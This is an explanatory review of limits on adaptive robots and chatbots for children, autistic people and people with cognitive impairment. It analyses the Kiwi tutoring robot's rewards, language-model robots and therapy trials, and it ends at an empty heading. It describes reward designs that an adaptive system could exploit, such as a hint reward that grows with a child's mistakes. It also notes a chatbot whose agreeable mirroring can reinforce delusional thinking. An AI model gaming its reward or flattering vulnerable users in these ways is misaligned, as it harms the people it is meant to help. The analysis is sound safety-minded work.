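# Limits on AI systems that adapt to children, autistic people and people with cognitive impairment

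## Adaptive systems and the users at issue

A self-adapting system is a robot or chatbot that changes its behaviour in response to what it observes about its users. Examples include a tutoring robot that adjusts the difficulty of its exercises and a chatbot that draws on a user's earlier conversations. Developers build many such systems for children, autistic people and people with cognitive impairments. These are often socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction, such as coaching or teaching, rather than through physical work. These users may find it harder than others to notice that a system has changed, to judge whether the change is good for them, or to refuse it. This raises the question of which changes such a system should not make.

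### One exchange, step by step

A study at a Portuguese hospital shows a simple form of adaptation. In *Sequencing Matters*, Baraka, Couto and colleagues (2022) seated 11 young autistic children, one at a time, in front of NAO, a small humanoid robot placed between two video screens. The robot prompted the child to look at one of the screens. If the child looked, a short video played; if not, the robot tried a prompt at another level. A person behind a one-way mirror watched the child's gaze and signalled each success to the software, because the researchers thought eye-tracking too invasive and too inaccurate for children who move about a lot.

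The robot used by Baraka and colleagues carried out most of the steps of adaptation. It observed whether the child looked, then updated its user model, the information and estimates about a user from which a system chooses its behaviour. It then chose an action according to its policy, the rule that links situations to actions. Baraka and colleagues wrote that rule in advance, and the robot did not change it. A learning system adds two steps. It receives a reward, a number that its training makes as large as possible, and it changes its policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. Kiwi, a tutoring robot that researchers placed in the homes of autistic children, learned in this way.

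How well an adaptive system helps its user depends on what is counted in the score it tries to maximise. Suppose a robot teaches a child sums and sets an easier one after each mistake. If the robot earns a point for every correct answer, it can score highest by setting sums the child already knows, and the child will learn little.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

People use several words loosely for changes in a machine's behaviour. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of them by who starts the change, how it happens and what remains afterwards.

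| Term | Who starts the change | Basis of the change | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customisation | The user | An explicit choice | A setting, until the user revisits it | Choosing the robot's voice |
| Adaptation | The system | The immediate context, or data about people in general | Not necessarily anything about the individual | Speaking more quietly in a quiet room |
| Personalisation | The system | Inferences about one person | A user model that the system keeps updating | Matching feedback to a child's pace of learning |

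Real systems mix all three, and Andriella and colleagues treat the terms as regions on a continuum. Usage also varies. Baraka and colleagues reserve "personalisation" for differences between people and "adaptation" for changes in one person over time. The definitions in the table are more useful for setting limits because they show where a lasting record of a person is created. Such a record can be wrong, leak, or be kept longer than its purpose requires.

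Andriella and colleagues follow a robot's personalisation through six phases: design, data collection, modelling, interaction, evaluation and end of life, when an operator retires the robot and must decide what happens to its data. Across these phases they distinguish input (what the robot observes), modelling (what it infers) and output (what it changes in its behaviour). They trace five risks through the phases: loss of autonomy, biased user models, manipulation, privacy violations, and dehumanisation, by which they mean reducing a person to a profile to optimise. They concede that direct evidence of dehumanisation is still limited.

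A companion robot at home can build a much deeper and broader model of its user than a robot that teaches handwriting for one afternoon, because it meets the user repeatedly and covers an open range of topics. Mistakes in short encounters are usually easier to reverse, although a brief meeting can still affect whether someone trusts or adopts a robot.

The framework is most useful for explaining why a system may fail to detect the harm it does. A robot that simplifies every task may end up with a user who attempts only simple tasks, which confirms its model of the user. If the designers measure engagement or task completion, they will count a growing loss of independence as success. Andriella and colleagues based the framework on existing studies and expert workshops, and did not test whether designers who follow it produce safer robots. The framework is also mainly about robots, and it is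 uncertain how much of it applies to chatbots. People often respond more strongly to an agent that is physically present, but the comparisons of trust that Andriella and colleagues cite gave mixed results.

### Four speeds of change

The fastest adaptation happens within a conversation. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that helps people in dementia care recall their own past. The software uses the user's latest words, the memory prompt on display and estimates of emotion from face and voice to decide whether each reply should support, elaborate, affirm or guide. A language model then writes the reply. The model does not change, and the adjustment ends with the conversation unless the system stores something.

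At every turn, this robot retrieves a stored profile of personal details, meaningful activities, emotional triggers and care preferences. The profile is persistent memory, which is information from earlier sessions that a system uses in later ones, and it produces change across sessions. A chatbot that can take in a very long conversation does not necessarily have a proper memory because, as Medda and Gong (2026) point out in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, a long context has no separate record of where each item came from, how long to keep it or what purpose it may serve. Their design keeps separate records of observations, the care plan, unfinished tasks and outcomes, and its language model cannot directly alter the person's consent or care plan. They tested it on 18 constructed cases, without patients.

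Learning a policy for one user changes the rule for choosing actions as well as the facts the rule uses. The system can learn during an interaction, or developers can update it between sessions from recorded data. But one person supplies little data. Baraka and colleagues add that experimenting on the child is risky because a single "wrong step" may leave an autistic child unwilling to meet the robot again. Andriella and colleagues warn that a system with little data can fall back on stereotypes.

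Adaptation affects the most people when a developer retrains a shared model on feedback from many users. People rate answers, and the developer trains the next version to give more of what they liked. The new behaviour reaches everyone, including people who rated nothing and whose needs differ from the majority's. This training can also reinforce behaviour that users approve of but that harms them. Something similar can happen on a small scale if a developer builds one person's user model into a robot's default settings, because the robot then treats other people according to assumptions that fitted that person.

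Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. A user can close a conversation, and a carer can delete a profile if the system allows it. Undoing a learned policy requires a rollback, which returns the system's behaviour to an earlier, known version that someone must have kept. When a company hosts a shared model, the developer decides whether to roll it back, and the decision usually affects all users at once.

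### Children, autistic people and people with cognitive impairments

A cognitively vulnerable user is a person whose age, disability or condition makes it harder, in a given situation, to notice, judge or refuse a system's influence. The definition includes the situation because the same teenager may be guarded with a chatbot about personal matters but accept whatever answer it gives to a homework question.

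Trust is the best-documented concern with children. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary-school students worked on a geometry problem with a social robot. After all of them had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot argued for a wrong one. Three students accepted it at once and eleven more did so after a debate, while eight held out. The experiment was small and had no human tutor for comparison, so it cannot show that robots are especially persuasive, but it does show that students often gave up a right answer even when they had evidence for it. Age probably matters too. In the earlier research that the paper reviews, children under ten tended to conform to robots, while adults resisted in many studies but not all.

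Teenagers may trust a chatbot for answers but not with emotional matters. One Chinese student in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) would "definitely believe" a chatbot that contradicted an answer the student was unsure of, but many participants assumed that AI has no emotions and kept emotional matters out of their conversations. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. Users would lose that benefit if an adaptive system learned to sound confident because they liked it.

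Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication together with focused interests or repetitive behaviour. It does not imply intellectual disability. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States. Of the 5,292 children whose records covered cognitive ability, 39.6 per cent had an intellectual disability.

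For many autistic people, an adaptive system is difficult because it changes. In *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, Dubois-Sage, Jacquet and colleagues (2024) give predictability as one of the main reasons robots appeal to autistic people, although the benefits they review vary from study to study. In *Predictable robots for autistic children*, Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021) varied how predictably a robot behaved in sessions with 24 autistic children. The children kept taking part with the less predictable robot, but they seemed to look away from the activity more as time went on. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and the children's language ability and the severity of their autistic features also affected how they engaged. In *How healthcare systems are experienced by autistic adults in the United Kingdom*, autistic adults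 report that consistency and advance information reduced anxiety about appointments. Andriella and colleagues accordingly recommend "bounded" exploration for autistic children, in which a robot may try new things, but gradually, openly and, where appropriate, together with carers or clinicians.

Two experiments suggest that designers who want to know how much a system influences an autistic user will have to look at that user and that task, rather than assume that autistic people are generally easier or harder to influence. *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism* (Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 autistic adults with 30 non-autistic adults. When rating T-shirts, both groups moved towards other people's opinions about equally. When estimating the number of dots on a screen, the autistic group moved less, but nine people who never revised an estimate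 accounted for the difference. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* (Dando, Buchanan and Maras, 2026), 394 adults each saw one interview. Among those who saw a liar, 74 per cent of the autistic participants and about 56 per cent of the others judged the account true. Neither experiment involved a robot or chatbot.

Dementia, intellectual disability and brain injury can all affect memory and reasoning, but they follow different courses. Dementia usually gets worse over time, intellectual disability begins during development, and brain injury often happens suddenly and may be followed by some recovery. Findings about one condition therefore need new evidence before anyone applies them to another. Memory loss, whatever its cause, creates a particular difficulty with adaptation, because someone who does not remember last week's session with a robot is unlikely to notice that it behaves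 differently this week.

A diagnosis does not determine which decisions a person can make. Medda and Gong note that under the law of England and Wales capacity is specific to each decision and may fluctuate. A care-home resident may be able to choose a meal but not to weigh up the risks of joining a trial, a contrast drawn in *Maximising inclusivity in care home research*. In the final survey round of *Optimizing Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, a study across 33 countries, 96.4 per cent of experts endorsed recommendations that start by assuming capacity and allow for it to vary by decision and over time. In *Development and pilot validation of a European ethical framework for decision-making*, Schou-Juul, Gordijn and colleagues (2026) considered organising their guidance by stage of dementia but dropped the idea because individual trajectories vary too much. An AI system that set limits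 by diagnosis or stage alone would fail to account for this variation.

### Why consent and feedback weaken

Users can ordinarily protect themselves from unwelcome adaptation by declining it beforehand or by objecting once they see what it does.

Any user may consent to a system without knowing all that it does. Andriella and colleagues observe that people agree to a recording of their voice or image, and the system then infers their health, mood or relationships, which they may not know it can do. A self-adapting system adds to the problem because the behaviour a person accepted in the first week may be gone by the tenth. People with dementia also change. Researchers quoted in *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* worried that someone able to consent now might soon lose that ability, and equally that they might exclude someone on a bad day who could have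 taken part shortly afterwards. A parent or carer can sometimes decide instead, but the user has to live with the result.

People do not always put their objections into words. *Better Conversations with Primary Progressive Aphasia and other rare dementias (BCPPA plus)* describes a dementia trial in which staff review a person's participation if that person shows even non-verbal signs of reluctance. A chatbot that receives only typed text cannot detect these signs. A robot can at least give users regular chances to stop. The one in *Promoting Social Engagement With a Multi-Role Dancing Robot for In-Home Autism Care* asks an autistic child after every turn whether to continue, which also makes the session more predictable.

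Feedback is unreliable for several reasons. A thumbs-up records that a child trusts a chatbot but not why, and *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* adds that most existing trust scales were made for adults. Children may also give the answer they think adults want. In *Who will you imitate?*, children reported imitating a robot more than the video recordings showed, and the researchers suspect that the children chose the answer they judged "right". Behaviour can mislead too. The children in the study by Schadenberg and colleagues kept participating while their attention drifted, so a system rewarded for participation would have missed the problem. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or be refusing the drug. A system that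 treats every missed dose as forgetting will learn to remind more insistently, and will override the person's decision if they are refusing the drug.

### The cost of refusing all adaptation

Fixed systems would avoid these problems, but they are usually designed for an average user, and many of the people at issue are far from that average. Therapists who work with autistic children look for what Baraka and colleagues call the "just-right challenge", which is easy enough to hold the child's attention and hard enough to bring progress. No single setting provides that challenge for every child, or for one child over several months.

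*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports that users of mental health chatbots name generic replies and the lack of memory across sessions among the main shortcomings. The finding concerns users in general, but a person who struggles to remember or explain their own history is plausibly at a greater disadvantage with a system that keeps none of it.

The same feature can help and harm users, so a ban on adaptation would remove the support along with the danger. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) reports that the chatbot helped autistic users think and get started on tasks. The paper also warns that users might lose the ability to start without the chatbot, and that its suggestions might pressure them to hide autistic ways of expressing themselves. The chatbot's agreeable mirroring validated how they thought, but it could also reinforce delusional thinking.

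Andriella and colleagues outline a middle course for a robot that gives exercises to older adults with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. The robot adapts the difficulty of the exercises, the frequency of reminders and the way it encourages people. It avoids emotional persuasion and stores only what the task requires. Users can override its recommendations or temporarily turn off adaptation, and therapists check the user model for errors. The robot is only a worked example and nobody has tested it, but its rules meet the full definition of adaptation limits, which are stated restrictions on what a system may change, learn from, remember or aim for with a user. Designers of any real system also have to decide what may adapt, within what bounds and under whose control.

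## How a tutoring robot adapts to an autistic child

Kiwi, the tutoring robot mentioned earlier, dates from the late 2010s and is simple by current standards. It is still a useful example because its designers at the University of Southern California published the rules by which it learned, so anyone can work out what it could change and which changes raised its score. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) describe placing Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7, where it taught early mathematics for a month or more without a human operator.

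### What happens in a session

Kiwi looks like an owl, stands about 30 centimetres tall and sits on a child-sized table with a touchscreen. Its software has five controllers, each for one kind of speech: disclosure (the robot talks about itself), promise (it commits to something), instruction (it sets a task), feedback (it responds to the child's work) and inquiry (it asks the child a question). A "meta-controller" activates them in turn.

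At the start of a session, Kiwi says it is a space explorer and needs the child's help to reach a certain planet. It promises they will get there if they complete the day's games. After the games, it congratulates the child and asks open-ended questions about the child's day. Only the instruction and feedback controllers learn from the child.

Clabaugh and colleagues report ten types of game, although their list names nine. In most, the child works with numbers or patterns, for example by dragging moon rocks into a box, choosing the galaxy with more stars or sharing stars equally between two "alien pets". In one, the child identifies what an alien is feeling. Every game has five levels of challenge. The software picks the games at random, so the instruction controller learns only which level to set.

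Kiwi gives the child a hint after each of the first five mistakes in a game. Suppose Kiwi asks for five energy crystals in a box and the child puts in three. The mildest hint repeats that the box needs five. A stronger one suggests counting aloud, the next points out that there are too few, and the strongest tells the child to add two more. After a sixth mistake, Kiwi suggests trying something else and moves on.

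### How Kiwi learns which level to set

After each game, the instruction controller receives a reward that depends on the level of challenge, c, and the number of mistakes, m:

R = c if m ≤ 5

R = −c if m > 5

A level 4 game therefore earns 4 points if the child makes five mistakes or fewer and loses 4 points if the child makes more. Dawson (2020) explains in *Socially Assistive Robot Helps Children with Autism Learn* that the aim was to make the games as hard as possible without causing the child to make too many mistakes.

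Kiwi learns from these rewards by Q-learning, a method of trial and error. The software keeps a table with one number for each combination of game and level, which estimates how much reward that level brings in that game. Ten games and five levels make 50 numbers. After each game, the software moves the relevant number part of the way towards the latest result:

Q(g, c) ← Q(g, c) + α [R + γ max Q(g′, c′) − Q(g, c)]

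Q(g, c) is the estimate for level c in game g. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves. The term γ max Q(g′, c′) adds the best estimate for the next game, scaled down by a factor γ, so that a system can take later rewards into account. This makes little difference here because the level Kiwi sets does not affect which game comes next, so on average the term adds the same amount to every level.

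Clabaugh and colleagues do not state the values of α and γ, or how often the robot tried a level other than the one with the highest estimate. The example below assumes a learning rate of 0.5, starting estimates of zero and no future reward. All four attempts are at the same type of game.

| Attempt | Level | Result | Reward | Old estimate for that level | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
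| 1 | 4 | More than five mistakes | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | Five mistakes or fewer | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | Five mistakes or fewer | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | Five mistakes or fewer | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

After the second attempt, level 3 has the highest estimate, and a robot that always chose the highest would stay there. To find out that the child can now manage level 4, the robot has to try that level twice more despite the recorded failure, because level 3 still leads by 1.5 to 1 after the third attempt. Level 4 leads only after the fourth attempt, and the robot then returns to it as its normal choice. These extra trials let the robot correct an estimate lowered by a child's bad day, but the child will fail some of them.

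Over many games the estimates settle around the average reward, which makes the rule fairly cautious about failure. If a child always passes level 3 and passes level 4 with probability p, level 4 earns 4p − 4(1 − p) points on average. That exceeds the 3 points from level 3 only when p is above 0.875, so the child has to pass level 4 more than seven times in eight before the robot settles there. The rule is much less cautious about struggle, because a game with five mistakes earns as much as a game with none. A child who played 13 games in a session, roughly the average, could make 65 mistakes without the robot receiving a negative reward.

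### A flaw in the reward for hints

The feedback controller learns in the same way which of the four hints to give in each game, which adds 40 numbers to the table. Its reward depends on the strength of the hint, f, from 1 to 4, on the number of mistakes, m, and on the number of times the child has asked for help, h:

R = −f / (m + h + 1) + 5 if m ≤ 5

R = −f / (m + h + 1) if m > 5

Clabaugh and colleagues wanted the robot to give as little help as possible without letting the child make too many mistakes or heavily penalising requests for help. The equation favours milder hints. After one mistake and no request for help, the mildest hint earns 4.5 points and the strongest earns 3.

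But mistakes and requests for help appear in the denominator, so each one shrinks the penalty. The strongest hint earns 3 points after one mistake and about 4.3 after five. The score keeps rising with the child's mistakes up to the sixth. A strong hint that solves the child's problem at once earns less than a series of mild hints that leave the child struggling, which seems to conflict with the purpose of a tutor.

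It is unclear how much this affected the children. The graph of results shows the hint reward on a scale from 0 to 1, but the printed equation gives at least 3 points whenever the child stays within the limit. The researchers may have rescaled the numbers, or the robot may have run a different formula. Either way, the rule is one line long, so a reviewer could find the problem by hand.

### What happened in the homes

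The 17 children were 15 boys and two girls. All had a diagnosis of mild to moderate autism and an intelligence score above 70, so the study provides little evidence about the many autistic children who also have an intellectual disability. Kiwi stayed in each home for at least 30 days, and for 41 on average. Families could switch it on whenever they liked. The first two children received an unfinished system, so there are no personalisation data for them. A third child did not take the final tests.

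The level of challenge began to settle only after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions. The average child completed 14 sessions, so the robot was still searching for the right level during most of the typical child's time in the study. It had 50 combinations to learn, and 100 games provide only two trials of each. The researchers used a model of children's performance to make the robot's first predictions, but that model came from single sessions with 31 preschool children who were not autistic. The hints settled faster, after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

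All 16 children who took both rounds of mathematics tests improved. The gains were statistically significant for numerical operations (p = 0.002) and mathematical reasoning (p < 0.001), with effect sizes of 0.53 and 0.54, about half a standard deviation. The average gain on each test was about seven points, on a scale where typical children score around 100.

These gains are not good evidence that adaptation works. The study had no control group, and all the children were in full-time education and therapy throughout. They also took the same test twice within weeks, and those who started lowest tended to gain most, which often happens on a second test even without teaching. No child used a version of Kiwi with fixed levels for comparison. Clabaugh and colleagues note that children improved whether or not the robot found a suitable level for them. One child gained 15 and 12 points even though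 neither the level of challenge nor the level of hints settled, but the paper gives contradictory figures for how many games this child played. Controlled trials of other robots provide a better test.

The researchers had enough usable video and audio to analyse engagement for seven children. They counted a child as engaged when the child paid full attention, responded to the robot at once or sought guidance from someone else in the room. On average the children were engaged for 65 per cent of the time, with no significant rise or fall over the month (p = 0.99). They were engaged about 70 per cent of the time if Kiwi had spoken in the last minute, and less than half the time if it had not. However, in a later account of the same laboratory's work, *Robot Tutors Read Children's Emotions As They Learn*, Hsu (2023) reports that the children paid less attention and took longer to respond as time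 went on. It is therefore uncertain whether Kiwi held the children's interest all month.

Children for whom the robot settled on a low level were also less engaged (a rank correlation of 0.84 between level and engagement). Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children sat through many games that were too hard before the robot found their level. If so, the robot's learning period was worst for the children who found mathematics hardest. With only seven children in the study, the cause could equally run the other way, since a child who pays little attention will make more mistakes and end up on a lower level.

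### The limits in the design

Kiwi's design contains several limits on adaptation, though its designers did not set out to write them. The robot can learn only to choose among five levels and four hints, so it cannot learn to flatter a child, prolong a session or ask more personal questions. The whole learned policy is 90 numbers, which a therapist could print on one page.

The rewards depend only on how the child does at the games and how much help the child gets, not on time spent with the robot or affection for it. Rewarding engagement was a realistic alternative. *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (2020) describes software trained on the recordings of the seven children, and Dawson reports that it could tell whether a child was engaged with about 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers ran it only after the study. If Kiwi had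 been rewarded for engagement during the sessions, it might have learned to talk more, because children paid more attention just after it spoke, whether or not they learned anything.

Leaving engagement out also had a drawback. Hsu reports that Kiwi could not win back children's attention because it could not detect boredom, confusion or frustration. Zhonghao Shi, who led the later work, suggests that a robot could offer a confused child a hint and a frustrated child a break. Designers could make this possible without rewarding the robot for engagement, by letting signs of frustration trigger a break but not affect the robot's score.

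The cap on mistakes ends a game that is going badly, but it applies only within a single game. The published rules don't limit how many games a child may fail in a row.

Pakkar, Clabaugh and colleagues (2020), in *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use for Children*, report that the system ran without an internet connection and that only the difficulty of the games varied, while the content and Kiwi's character stayed the same. This constancy is an advantage for autistic children who rely on predictability, compared with a robot whose manner changes from week to week.

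Such narrow adaptation did not meet the needs of two children. One found even the highest level too easy and gave the robot, Kiwi, the lowest average score for adaptability. The other was afraid of Kiwi's movements and voice. Kiwi could not learn to move less or speak more quietly, so the family covered it with a towel for a couple of weeks. The child was more comfortable playing the games with the robot covered, but still reacted badly once the towel came off, and the parents asked the researchers to take Kiwi away early.

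### What the limits leave open

These limits apply only to what Kiwi learns, not to the lines its designers wrote for it, and some of those lines put social pressure on the child. Kiwi says it is a companion who is far from home and cannot get back without help. It promises to reach the planet if the child finishes all the day's games, so a child who wants to stop early has to let it down in the story. Clabaugh and colleagues encouraged but did not require the children to play every game, and a young child may not see the difference.

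The story was meant to build a relationship. Clabaugh and colleagues describe disclosures as a way to foster "reciprocity and solidarity" between human and robot. Pakkar and colleagues also used the story to prepare children for the robot's departure, by presenting Kiwi as a temporary guest. They interviewed eight of the children and their families, and most of the children regarded Kiwi as a friend. Two siblings worried about it leaving. Whether or not such attachment does harm, the reward could not have detected it, because a child who keeps going out of concern for Kiwi gets the same score as one who keeps going because the level is right.

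The robot's design also gives little indication of what data the study collected. The learning rules use only the game, the level or hint, the mistakes and the requests for help, but two cameras also recorded the children at home for research. A parent who asked only what the robot learned from would not have heard about the video.

### When a language model writes the robot's words

*THRIVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that guides children through movement exercises in a virtual environment. In an earlier study, the same team found that children grew bored when the robot repeated the same wording across sessions, so they used GPT-4, a language model, to produce many versions of each message with the same meaning. The robot still tells a child to speed up or slow down, but in different words. This is a modest change, because people can still list what the robot may tell the child, even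 if they no longer write every sentence.

ELLA is a storytelling robot that teaches vocabulary to children aged 4 to 6. Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026, *ELLA*) tested it for eight days in the homes of ten children. Two of the children had an autism diagnosis and a third was being assessed for one. Parents choose four words for the child to learn and themes that the child likes. A language model writes the stories and the main questions in advance, and the researchers checked all of them before the children heard them. After each story, the robot asks whether the child liked it, what happened in it and how the child might use the new word. A second language model writes follow-up questions in response to what the child has just said.

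ELLA adapts by passing the child's words to the language model, which picks a teaching strategy, such as offering fewer choices, and then writes the robot's sentence. It has no counterpart to Kiwi's reward or table of estimates. Facial expressions and gestures still come from a fixed library, but there are too many possible sentences for anyone to list or check beforehand.

The designers also limited ELLA to four stories a day, each with only two questions that lead to follow-ups. A separate program screens the live replies and has the language model generate a new one if it finds unsafe content. Antony and colleagues saw no unsafe or inappropriate content in the logs. On average, the children recognised 2.6 more of their four words after the eight days than before, but the study had no comparison group.

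The errors that did occur were less dramatic and harder to filter. Children give Kiwi their answers on a touchscreen, so it can check whether they are right. ELLA has to recognise a small child's speech in a noisy room, and it sometimes implied that a correct answer was wrong or said goodbye when the child had asked for another story. A filter for unsafe content will not stop a polite but mistaken correction. Children took such errors personally, and one four-year-old decided that ELLA "doesn't want to talk to me".

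To teach the word "somersault", the language model wrote a question that invited the child to perform one. The researchers removed it when they checked the questions in advance, but they could not check the live follow-up questions this way. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that safeguards on language models generally reduce the risk of bad behaviour but do not guarantee that it won't happen, and that a conversation can go wrong gradually even when each reply looks acceptable. Such gradual failure is less likely in ELLA's short exchanges than in an open-ended conversation.

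There is little evidence yet on how autistic children respond to generated speech. Antony and colleagues had too few autistic participants to compare them with the others. *Echo-Teddy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model robot designed specifically for autistic students, but the robot is an early prototype. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* lists generated conversation among three blind spots that researchers need to address as they work towards clinical validation.

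A designer could try to combine the two approaches by letting a table like Kiwi's choose the level and the hint while a language model supplies the wording. The choices would then stay few enough to inspect. But Kiwi's estimates are reliable only if each hint stays the same every time the robot gives it. If the language model sometimes turns "try counting aloud" into a sentence that gives away the answer, the robot will record the child's success under the mild hint and underestimate how much help the child needs.

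## What robot trials show about adaptation

The best evidence on therapy robots for autistic children comes from two trials that assigned each child's treatment at random. David, Baxter and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* that children in each trial did about as well with a robot as with standard treatment. Neither trial compared an adaptive robot with a fixed one, so it remains unclear whether adaptation helped.

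### Robot therapy against standard therapy

The first trial took place in Romania with 69 autistic children, whose average age was 4.4 years. Each child attended 12 sessions. Eight were treatment and four were assessments, as Silviu Matu, a member of the trial team, explains in a chapter of *NAO, a humanoid robot as a therapeutic mediator* (Palestra, De Carolis and colleagues).

*The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which one group of children practised with a NAO robot and the other with a therapist. The exercises covered imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as someone else, for instance by following their gaze. The robot or therapist gave an instruction, waited, and then praised the child or suggested another try. After three failed attempts, a therapist at the side of the table helped.

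The exercises had several levels of difficulty, and a child who reached top performance at one level moved to the next. At the easiest level of joint attention, the partner pointed at a picture, looked at it and said "look". At the next level the partner pointed and looked without speaking, and at the hardest the partner only looked. Billing and colleagues describe the same scripts and levels for children with a robot partner and children with a human partner, so both groups had this adaptation. Any difference between the groups would therefore be due to the partner rather than the adaptation.

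Matu reports that imitation, turn-taking and overall autism symptoms improved about equally in the two groups. Joint attention did not clearly improve in either. The children who worked with the robot showed more positive emotion and made more eye contact with their partner, but their partner was the robot, so the eye contact result does not show that they looked more at people.

The second trial tested a simpler, portable version for schools and homes. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021) describes its development. A psychologist controlled the robot from a tablet, so it did not adapt by itself. David and colleagues found that results for the 63 children, whose average age was 5.9 years, were equivalent to those of standard treatment over five sessions.

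Matu's earlier account of the portable version, in Palestra and colleagues, instead describes 79 children aged 3 to 10, three treatment sessions with an assessment before and after, and a comparison group on a waiting list. The robot group improved more in imitation, but not in joint attention or turn-taking. The two accounts may describe different samples or analyses, or the waiting children may have continued with their usual treatment. The difference matters because doing better than a waiting list is a much easier test than matching an established treatment.

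The first trial excluded children with any other neurodevelopmental disorder, which rules out the many autistic children who also have an intellectual disability. The portable version was open to any child with a diagnosis or clinical signs of autism who could follow the instructions.

HealthDay (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that such technology can reduce the human workload of therapy. In these trials, a robot session still required two adults. One sat with the child. The other checked the robot's decisions in the first trial, or operated it from the tablet in the portable version. A robot that needed less supervision might save staff time, but the trials do not show that it would work as well or be as safe. One of the researchers, Alexandre Mazel, worked for SoftBank Robotics, which made NAO.

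### What an equivalence result means

The trial registration, Babes-Bolyai University's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, describes the first trial as an equivalence trial. In such a trial, researchers set a margin beforehand, which is the smallest difference between two treatments that would matter. They then estimate the actual difference, with a confidence interval to show the uncertainty, and can call the treatments equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. For example, if the margin is 3 points on a symptom scale, an estimated difference of 0.5 with an interval from −1.5 to 2.5 would show equivalence. If the interval ran from −4 to 5, the result would be inconclusive because the trial was too small.

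The size of the trial therefore limits how precisely it can establish equivalence. With about 35 children in each group, the 90 per cent interval usually used to test equivalence extends roughly 0.4 standard deviations either side of the unadjusted difference in final scores. That is only slightly less than the half a standard deviation that children gained in the Kiwi study. Adjusting for each child's starting score can narrow the interval, but a trial of this size could still miss a modest disadvantage of the robot.

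Billing and colleagues report that researchers assigned 70 children to the trial's two groups, but nine left after the first assessment, some because their skills were already high. Only 61 received treatment, so the 69 children in the published trial probably include some who left early. If the researchers counted those children in the main comparison, the two groups would tend to look more alike.

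Equivalence also doesn't show that either treatment worked. The two treatments had equivalent results for joint attention, but neither clearly improved it. Where the children in the first trial did improve, some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because they were all receiving other treatment at their centres and young children develop quickly. Measuring how much would have required a group that received neither the robot nor the matching human sessions.

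*Robot assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, a PsyPost article, describes a trial with three groups. Some children did 12 weekly sessions of games, stories, singing and dancing with the robot NAO, others did the same activities with a therapist, and a third group had no intervention. Social communication improved more in the robot group than in the other two. The trial does not show what adaptation added to this result. The researchers assessed the children before and after the 12 weeks, so it also does not show whether the advantage lasted.

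### Adding a robot to an existing therapy

A Dutch trial with 73 autistic children aged 3 to 8, all with an IQ of at least 70, tested a robot as an addition to therapy (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021, *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*). The therapy, Pivotal Response Treatment, builds on a child's own interests. If a child wants a toy, for example, the adult waits for the child to ask or prompts a request, then gives the child the toy. Parents learn to do the same at home.

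Of the 73 children, 25 had this treatment without a robot, 25 had it with one, and 23 had the clinic's usual care. The treatment took 20 weekly sessions, including 14 for parent and child together. In the robot group, a NAO robot took part in the first 15 minutes of each of those 14 sessions, or three and a half hours in all. The therapist controlled the robot and chose its prompts, so it did not adapt by itself. In both treatment groups, therapists matched the goals to the child's current abilities.

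When the treatment ended, parents' ratings of social communication did not differ significantly between the groups. Three months later, the robot group had improved more than the other two groups, by almost 0.9 standard deviations. Half the children in the robot group had improved by more than a quarter on the parents' scale, compared with 12 per cent of those given the same treatment without a robot and 20 per cent of those in usual care.

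Parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot, which could have influenced their ratings. Clinicians who did not know the child's group also assessed autism symptoms at the end of treatment. They placed 64 per cent of the robot group in a less severe category than before, compared with 14 per cent of the group without a robot and 22 per cent of the usual-care group. But teachers' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did ratings of overall improvement by psychiatrists, who also did not know the children's groups.

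These findings are promising, but the robot may not have caused the difference. One therapist, also one of the two lead researchers, ran all the robot sessions, so she may account for part of the effect. Five children in the robot group continued the treatment alongside another intervention, while none in the group without a robot did. Nine children in the group without a robot stopped the treatment early, compared with four in the robot group. The robot may have kept families involved, but the researchers link the departures to other psychiatric or family problems.

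Parents in the robot group may also have learned less of the method. They watched the therapist and robot for a third of each session before practising. At the end, they carried out 20 per cent of the steps correctly on video, compared with 36 per cent for parents whose sessions had no robot. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the robot, and the children in the robot group did not do worse. Still, a robot takes up time that an adult could have spent practising with the child, and a trial that tests only the child will not show this loss of practice.

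### A month at home

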